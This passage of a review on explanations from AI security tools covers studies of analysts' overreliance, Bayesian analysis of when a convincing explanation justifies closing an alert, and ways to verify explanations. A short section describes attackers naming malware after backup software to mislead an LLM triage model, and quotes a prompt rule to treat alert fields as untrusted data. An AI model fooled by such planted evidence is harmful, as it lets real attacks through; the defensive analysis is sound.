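These were single interviews, one with an expert on logs and one with an expert on PDF malware. Neither expert had to act on a wrong verdict, so the interviews cannot measure overreliance, but they do show that experts can be hard to convince. Two other experts who looked at explanations of image classifiers were both critical. One said that such explanations "need to be validated" before anyone bases decisions on them.

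### Analysts at work with explanations

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 24 people simulated alerts with an AI recommendation. Half were security analysts, and the others were graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person judged 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation:

- a bar showing the model's confidence;
- a written reason of two or three sentences;
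- a counterfactual, which describes a change to the alert that would have altered the recommendation;
- a combination of the confidence bar and an optional written reason.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 |

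Rajhans reports that participants decided fastest with written reasons, which they read quickly and sometimes accepted uncritically. Novices in particular trusted these reasons too much. Counterfactuals took longer and required the most mental effort, but led to more correct decisions. This fits the idea that explanations help when they lead people to test a verdict rather than just read about it.

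The study does not report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations, so the warning about novices rests mainly on trust ratings and observed behaviour. It also had no group without explanations. Rajhans calls the last column "trust calibration", but a trust questionnaire measures how much people trust a tool, not whether they trust it more when it is right. With 96 decisions per style, the 11-point gap between written reasons and the combined display is about ten decisions. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary. Surprisingly, it still makes written reasons the main form of explanation for junior analysts.

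Analysts can also ignore explanations. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added SHAP charts to a detector of malicious PDF files and macros that a team of 11 analysts used in their daily work. The researchers recorded the analysts' actions for 36 days before the change, when a simpler explanation was available, and for 43 days after it.

The detector raised 2,834 alerts in these two periods, and analysts escalated 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation for two of nine escalated alerts and the new one for two of eight. The researchers found no improvement in the accuracy of the analysts' decisions. The charts were in a separate program from the one where analysts recorded their conclusions, and some analysts had missed the training session. Analysts also had other evidence that was easier to use, including the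 suspicious file itself.

Seventeen cases are far too few to detect a moderate change in accuracy or overreliance. The analysts agreed with the detector in 15 of the 16 escalated cases where it gave a definite verdict, but this does not show whether they accepted its mistakes among the thousands of alerts they did not escalate. Only one analyst completed the survey about trust. The study provides better evidence about how much attention people pay to explanations. The analysts had come to trust the detector as one source among several, and checking its reasoning was not part of their job. The three interviewees who maintained the model and needed to find its errors were more interested in the explanations.

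More recent tools come with warnings for analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathers evidence and drafts reports for a SOC, while the analyst makes the final decision. Two researchers working in the SOC tried it first. Experienced analysts could then use it voluntarily for four months, after a briefing on treating its output as support rather than authority. This cautious rollout excluded newcomers, the group that trusted written reasons too readily in Rajhans's study.

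Direct tests of how analysts respond to convincing but wrong verdicts are hard to find. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little research on how different trust signals affect analysts' decisions, especially where one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. Most of the evidence on overreliance therefore comes from studies of people who aren't security analysts, doing other tasks.

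### Explanations that made errors easier to accept

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier studies that seemed to show explanations improving decisions used an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would have improved their results, even if they stopped thinking about the reviews.

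Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a written argument for an answer.

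People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This often made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The experiment included explanations written by human experts, so poor machine-generated explanations are unlikely to be the whole reason for the lack of improvement.

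A pilot study with 150 participants suggested that explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers less when the display highlights words for both possible answers than when it highlights only words for the AI's choice. For example, highlighting both a cheerful opening sentence and a complaint at the end of a review gives the reader a reason to read both. But participants did somewhat better overall when the display explained only the AI's choice. *ContextBuddy* (2025), an assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, goes further in its user study by presenting evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one.

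Technical experience does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a model designed to be readable to examine predictions of income. The researchers built in or asked about six common problems with data and models. For example, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

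On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One saw the jump in the chart that revealed the artefact but took it as confirmation, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues gave some participants scrambled charts that presented the least important features as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it and did not express significantly more suspicions about it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. The deployment was hypothetical, and participants judged a whole model rather than individual outputs. The result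 still matters for security because people with similar skills maintain detectors and may be the only ones able to notice an artefact.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested misleading explanations. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and had sound explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their trust was based on.

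| Stated basis for trust | Wrong answer, misleading explanation | Right answer, sound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished between right and wrong answers much better, mainly because they trusted right answers more. They rated wrong answers nearly the same as people who relied on the explanation did.

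Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones. Misleading explanations were most effective when they resembled expert advice, and security tools tend to present their findings in the same style.

The ratings measure trust, not overreliance, because participants did not have to accept or reject an answer. Scores around 4.5 are only slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants trusted both right and wrong answers only moderately. The study shows that convincing explanations can make right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. It does not show how often an ordinary tool produces such explanations, because the researchers removed the least convincing ones beforehand and three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

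None of these three studies used security tasks. Analysts can consult logs, files and colleagues, which participants in an online experiment usually cannot. But analysts may have less time than those participants, and a harder question to answer than whether someone liked a beer.

### Explanations that made people more careful

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account of the effort of checking in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups, it also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

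In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In large mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking a marked path for walls takes much less effort than solving a large maze alone.

The form of the explanation also mattered. The second experiment replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but required the reader to trace every step on the maze. People who received written directions accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. This result is contrary to the idea that any explanation increases overreliance by making a model seem more competent.

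In an exploratory test, the researchers coloured the part of the route after the illegal crossing blue. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. In a further experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, with 76 people, participants placed more value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with harder mazes.

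These results are good evidence that explanations do not inevitably increase overreliance. However, the researchers designed the mazes so that an error in the answer always appeared as an error in the explanation. Explanations from real detectors rarely reveal mistakes this way. When a detector wrongly flags a harmless transfer, the SHAP scores can still be accurate, leaving the analyst with no visible error like a maze route that passes through a wall.

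A study of fake news provides different evidence that explanations do not always increase trust. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, had 201 people review news stories, most of them with help from an AI that judged 75% of the stories correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw heatmaps of influential keywords, scores for related articles and their sources, or both.

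No type of explanation significantly increased agreement with the AI or its perceived accuracy. Agreement was close to 70% in every group except the one that saw only keyword heatmaps, where it was 51%. Participants' comments suggest that many realised the AI relied on certain words and found this a poor way to judge the news. Mohseni and colleagues regard the loss of trust as appropriate, given how limited the model was.

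Agreement includes accepting both right and wrong predictions, though, so it doesn't measure overreliance on its own. If the AI was right about 75% of the stories that participants judged, people who agreed with it only 51% of the time must have rejected at least about a third of its correct predictions. The heatmaps may have reduced overreliance, but they probably increased underreliance. Participants who saw them were also the worst at guessing what the AI would predict next. Seeing a reason they disliked made them doubt the AI but didn't help them recognise its mistakes.

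### When an explanation helps

Much of the difference between these results depends on whether the explanation for a wrong verdict is visibly flawed. The maze routes crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the study by Fan, Zhang and Yuan, the misleading explanations were coherent, and readers needed outside knowledge to reject them. Highlighted words in a review are an intermediate case, because the words do appear in the review but the rest of the text may contradict them.

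Checking an explanation also has to take little effort compared with doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as answering the question unaided. A written account of an attack can be like the written maze directions, because the analyst has to match each sentence to events in the logs. Links to those events would make the account easier to check.

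An easy check must test the conclusion, not only the facts cited with it. Lu and colleagues found that language models often cited real code but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and the models in Canale's study closed attack alerts while citing genuine events. An analyst who clicked on every link in such an explanation could become more confident in a wrong verdict.

Prior knowledge helps readers recognise a strange reason, as when participants objected to judging news by keywords, but this is useful only if the explanation gives the reason faithfully. It may also lead readers to reject a correct verdict when an unfamiliar feature does indicate an attack. Bhusal's malware expert avoided this mistake with SHAP's author feature by asking for examples of files where the feature had been useful.

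Changing the procedure can reduce overreliance even if the explanation stays the same. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. In earlier research that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, it led participants to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer correct ones, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *ContextBuddy* warns that experienced analysts, who may already distrust AI, could become too reluctant to use its advice.

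Incentives in a SOC may also differ from those in an experiment. The AI was wrong about one maze in five and one news story in four, so participants who checked its answers soon found mistakes. Suppose that only one in 1,000 "benign" verdicts hides an attack and that each verdict takes five minutes to check. An analyst would need about 83 hours to find one attack, and could easily decide after hundreds of correct verdicts that checking was pointless. The loss from a missed attack may justify the effort for the organisation, but the analyst also has other alerts to handle.

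Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment closer to these conditions. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while researchers varied the reasoning, source citations and confidence that the model displayed. To measure overreliance, the experiment would have to include some harmless alerts that the model labeled malicious and some malicious alerts that it labeled benign, and the wrong "benign" labels would have to be rare enough that the analysts did not expect them.

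## When an explanation is enough to act on

A convincing explanation is evidence for a verdict only if it would probably have been less convincing had the verdict been wrong. If a language model's explanations are just as convincing when its verdicts are wrong, they do not help the analyst tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Bayes' rule turns this principle into a calculation. Let *C* mean that the analyst finds the explanation convincing:

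P(wrong | C) / P(right | C) = [P(wrong) / P(right)] × [P(C | wrong) / P(C | right)]

The left side is the odds of a wrong verdict after the analyst has read a convincing explanation. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which leaves the odds unchanged if it is 1 and makes a wrong verdict much less likely if it is near 0.

### Closing an alert

Suppose 2% of the alerts a model labels "benign" are attacks. Investigating an alert carries a loss of 1 unit and always reveals an attack if there is one, while missing an attack carries a loss of 100. Closing an alert that has a probability *p* of being an attack carries an average loss of 100*p*, so investigating is better whenever *p* is above 1%. Without explanations, the analyst should investigate every alert.

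The table shows what happens to 10,000 "benign" verdicts, 200 of them wrong, if explanations convince the analyst of 90% of the correct verdicts and either 85% or 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Convincing in 85% of wrong cases | Convincing in 20% of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Right verdicts with a convincing explanation | 8,820 | 8,820 |
| Wrong verdicts with a convincing explanation | 170 | 40 |
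| Risk after a convincing explanation | 1.9% | 0.45% |
| Risk after an unconvincing explanation | 3.0% | 14% |
| Cheapest policy | Investigate everything | Close the convincing cases |
| Total cost | 10,000 | 5,140 |

Consider an AI whose explanations convince the analyst in 90% of the cases where it is right. If they also convince in 85% of the cases where it is wrong, a convincing explanation barely changes the risk, and the analyst still has to investigate. If they convince in only 20% of the wrong cases, the analyst can close the alert. The break-even point is where explanations convince about half as often in wrong cases as in right ones, so here the rate for wrong cases must be below about 44%.

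The cheaper policy still misses 40 attacks. A company that finds this unacceptable has set the cost of a missed attack too low. If it raises that cost to 300, the threshold falls to 0.33%, and even the better explanations no longer justify closing an alert.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) also value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. By that measure, the better explanations in the example are worth 4,860 units and the others nothing. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information about the world. It can help real analysts only by drawing their attention to something in the data that they would have missed. Looking up a backup schedule, by contrast, adds information that the model may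 never have had.

### Ratios from an experiment

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how often people accept right and wrong answers with different explanations. The participants were high-school graduates, and most could not solve the difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems alone. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The last two columns below apply the results to the invented alert with its 2% risk.

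| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Risk after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.90 | 1.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.78 | 1.6% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.77 | 1.6% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.72 | 1.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.69 | 1.4% |

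None of these explanations would bring the risk below 1%. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is thin, since each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and the full written reasoning did nearly as well. Participants also couldn't check the answers, whereas analysts can consult logs and colleagues, so the ratios show roughly what reading alone can achieve.

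Afroogh and colleagues cite a larger study with a similar finding, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure with help from a deliberately biased AI. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the AI also gave explanations, which did not help them recognise the bias.

A SOC could measure its own ratio by rechecking closed alerts, but wrong verdicts are rare. In the invented example, 1,000 rechecks would find about 20 wrong verdicts. If four of those had convincing explanations, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%, and the top of that range is almost at the break-even point.

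Attackers can also change the ratio. A rate of 20% measured on accidental mistakes is a poor guide to cases where a thief names a program after the company's backup software to make "benign" seem right. Canale's triage prompt tells the model to treat every alert field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. This may stop the model from following a planted command, but it can still accept a false name as evidence.

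### Blocking, patching and approving

Other decisions have other costs. Suppose that a detector's "malicious" verdicts are right 10% of the time and that isolating a harmless server costs 50. Checking first costs 1, plus another 10 in damage if the attack is real. If *q* is the probability of an attack, isolating the server at once is cheaper only if

50(1 − q) < 1 + 10q,

which means that *q* must be above about 82%. The explanations that justified closing an alert, with rates of 90% and 20%, raise the probability of an attack from 10% to only 33%. To justify immediate isolation, they could convince the analyst in only about 2% of wrong cases.

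If the suspected attack is ransomware that is already encrypting files, and delay costs 500 instead of 10, isolating the server is cheaper when the probability of a real attack is at least about 9%. The analyst should then act before reading any explanation.

A developer who patches code needs the right cause as well as the right verdict. Lu and colleagues found that roughly 30% of correct verdicts came with the wrong cause. If about the same share of reports name the wrong cause, and leaving the flaw in place is 100 times worse than having to check, then skipping the check makes sense only if the explanations convince the developer in no more than about 2% of the wrong cases. Few written explanations are likely to meet that standard. It is safer to write a test that triggers the flaw and run it before and after the patch. The test examines the code itself, so it matters little whether the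 explanation was faithful.

Faithfulness matters much more when a team approves a detector, because that decision covers thousands of verdicts that nobody will check. A detector is likely to produce sensible explanations whether or not it is sound. The Heartbleed detector, for example, had a sensible explanation and still missed every new attack. A strange explanation is stronger evidence of a problem, because a sound detector is less likely to produce one. Explanations can therefore give a team good grounds to reject a detector or test it further, but only weak grounds to approve it.

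### Checks that separate right verdicts from wrong ones

An analyst can lower the likelihood ratio by counting an explanation as convincing only after it has passed a check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier research. In only five did explanations clearly help people and AI do better together than either did alone, and all five used explanations that people could verify. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations qualified, so the pattern is only suggestive.

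**Comparing claims with raw logs or code** catches invented evidence and misread facts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) requires a model triaging money-laundering alerts to cite evidence in every paragraph and to list contradicting or missing evidence separately. A program checks that the cited records exist and returns any errors to the model for correction. For software flaws, *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes VERA, which makes a model record steps such as where a program frees memory and where it uses that memory again. Ordinary software then compares these steps with the source code and looks for contradictions in the reasoning.

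A second language model is a weaker check. In one of the paper's examples, an outdated code comment misled both the model that wrote the explanation and the model that judged it. If two independent checks each had a ratio of 0.22, passing both would give a ratio of about 0.05, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the first model adds almost nothing.

The comparison also has to use the original records. Canale's pipeline cuts each event's content to 400 characters, so a claim can match what the model received and still be false of the full log. Even true claims do not guarantee that the conclusion is correct. Canale's models, for example, closed attack alerts while citing genuine events.

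A "benign" verdict is also harder to verify than a "malicious" one. Fok and Weld point out that finding one illegal route through a maze does not prove that no legal route exists. Similarly, one log entry can prove an attack, but a search that finds nothing does not rule one out. Tsegai and colleagues therefore do not let their judge close an alert only because a search found nothing. They also tell it to base its confidence on the quality of the evidence rather than on how persuasive the arguments are.

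Analysts can catch many unfaithful explanations by changing the cause an explanation names and running the model again. If an explanation cites a transfer's size and hour but the verdict depends on the program's name, changing the size and hour won't change the verdict. Rajhans built a version of this test into an interface where analysts moved sliders to see how hypothetical changes to an alert affected the recommendation. Participants rated the workload of these counterfactuals at 58 out of 100, compared with 42 for written reasons.

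For code, a developer can fix the flaw the model named and ask again. *From SFT to RL* (2026) uses a similar grading rule. An answer about repaired code fails if the model still reports a flaw with exactly the same root cause. If the model reports a different flaw, the grade is "unknown", because the repaired code may contain other bugs.

This test shows only that the cause affected the model's verdict. The explanation for the false alarm about the "drop table" would pass, because renaming the table would stop the alarm. A true explanation can also fail the test if something else in the input is enough to produce the same verdict.

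**Searching for other sufficient feature sets** addresses that problem. For the PDF whose explanation named only JavaScript, the search would also find the time zone. Somebody still has to recognise the time zone as an artefact, and a complete search may take too long for a large model. For a language model, the search cannot cover information the model retains from training.

**Testing a detector on data from another source** can expose artefacts that nobody recognised, such as a dependence on familiar compilers. These tests miss artefacts that both datasets share, and they cannot show how the detector will handle a new type of attack. They also measure average performance, so they cannot show whether the verdict on a particular alert is right.

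A legitimate backup to a new provider could pass all four checks and still look like data theft. The transfer is large, late and bound for an unfamiliar address. These features do cause the verdict, there may be no rival set of features, and the detector may work well on other networks. To recognize the transfer as a backup, the analyst needs the administrator's ticket or the backup schedule.

### NIST's four principles

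The American standards agency NIST has published principles for AI systems that explain their outputs. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set them out as follows:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
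- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is close to what researchers in this field call faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. A detector could therefore satisfy the first three principles on every alert and still produce mostly false alarms.

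The knowledge-limits principle can reduce wrong verdicts before anyone reads an explanation. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program, which should decline to name a species if the picture shows an apple or a bird too blurred to identify. A detector can handle the equivalent of a blurred bird by withholding verdicts below a certain confidence, but this works only if its confidence is reliable.

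Files unlike the training data are harder to handle. MalConv classified some harmless files from an unfamiliar toolchain as malware with near-total confidence, so a confidence threshold would not have caught these errors. The developers would have needed a separate test of whether a file resembled the training data. The principles do not specify how accurate an explanation must be or how much confidence is enough, which depends on the consequences of the decision.

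### Better explanations or simpler models

Researchers disagree about how to make AI-assisted decisions safer, and some want to improve the explanations. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) tries this with detectors of Android malware, Windows malware and vulnerable code. It retrains the detectors using explanations, combines several attribution methods and scores larger units, such as whole functions, instead of single instructions. The retraining improved the paper's measure of interpretability by 21% to 82%, depending on the detector, without reducing accuracy. This could save a lot of work, since the paper cites an estimate that analyzing one malware sample by hand takes about 92 minutes.

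A more faithful explanation of a wrong verdict may be just as convincing as a less faithful one, in which case the likelihood ratio does not change. He et al. acknowledge that feature attributions cannot convey information that the detector's features leave out. Their system also explains only verdicts of "malicious" or "vulnerable", so it does not help an analyst who is about to close an alert.

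Others would avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read. According to Phillips and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on an opaque model unless someone can prove that no readable model is as accurate. She disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate.

Network security research partly supports both the argument and its limits. *Using Explainable AI for Neural Network-Based Network Attack Detection* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that decision trees and random forests already detect one attack on local networks well. Zou, Zhang and colleagues had built a neural network that detects another attack, DNS cache poisoning, which sends users to false internet addresses, with over 99% accuracy. They then used TRUSTEE to fit a readable decision tree to the network's answers.

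The tree's first split used a single bit in one packet's "time to live" counter. That bit separated 7,497 of the 9,215 samples in the malicious group from all the benign ones. It may reflect the attack, or only the machine that produced the attack traffic. Someone reading the tree can see what to test next, but the tree only imitates the network and may omit other things the network relies on.

The case for readable models is strongest when a team is choosing or approving a detector. They seem to help less with individual decisions. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which readable models did not lead to significantly better decisions than explanations of opaque models did. An analyst can understand a readable rule and still not know whether it applies to the server in question.

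### Explanations as arguments to be checked

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a language model's self-explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, not as a report of how the model reached its answer. A medical system, for example, could present evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They also suggest using different models to generate arguments for different positions.

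This proposal fits the likelihood-ratio principle well, because a search for counterarguments should succeed more often when the verdict is wrong. But Herrewijnen and colleagues did not test it, and the experiment by Palod and colleagues supports it only weakly. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem, 61.5% of judgements were right with arguments for and against, compared with 80.0% with no explanation. These groups were probably small, but the result suggests that a model's counterarguments could also lead a knowledgeable analyst to abandon a correct decision.

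Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation must be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but Fok and Weld argue that one is good enough for a single decision if it lets people verify the answer.

Fok and Weld are right when someone actually verifies the model's claim. If a report names a missing length check and a test confirms that the code overflows, the developer can safely repair it, even if the model reacted only to a comment in the code. But if the analyst does not check, or uses the explanation to predict how the model will treat the next alert, Herrewijnen and colleagues are right. They accept that self-explanations are not enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human oversight.

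### Verifying the system instead

Afroogh and colleagues want to verify the system instead of giving users explanations. They compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Clinical trials established that it was safe and effective. Their plan for AI includes standard tests for each field, expert review panels, certificates based on controlled trials, and continuing audits of the system's predictions.

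Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining an opaque model with a simpler one is self-defeating. If the simpler model is completely faithful, people can use it and discard the original. If it is not, people need another model to explain the difference, and so on without end. This argument assumes that an incomplete explanation is useless, but the tree that imitated the VPN detector was incomplete and still led researchers to a serious flaw. Afroogh and colleagues themselves accept that such tools are useful for finding faults in models.

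Their argument about users is stronger. An explanation describes the model, but the analyst has to decide whether the threat is real. A controlled trial directly measures how often the verdicts are right, which gives the analyst the starting risk, such as the 2% in the invented example. Without that figure, the analyst cannot decide whether to close an alert, even if the likelihood ratio is known.

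The comparison with medicine fails because attackers adapt. Malware authors can study a certified detector and alter their programs until it misses them. Canale's pipeline, for instance, missed most attacks of unfamiliar types. A certificate would have to state which attacks the trial covered and expire when attackers' methods or the company's network changed. Between trials, rechecking a sample of closed alerts would give the team some warning if the 2% figure was out of date.
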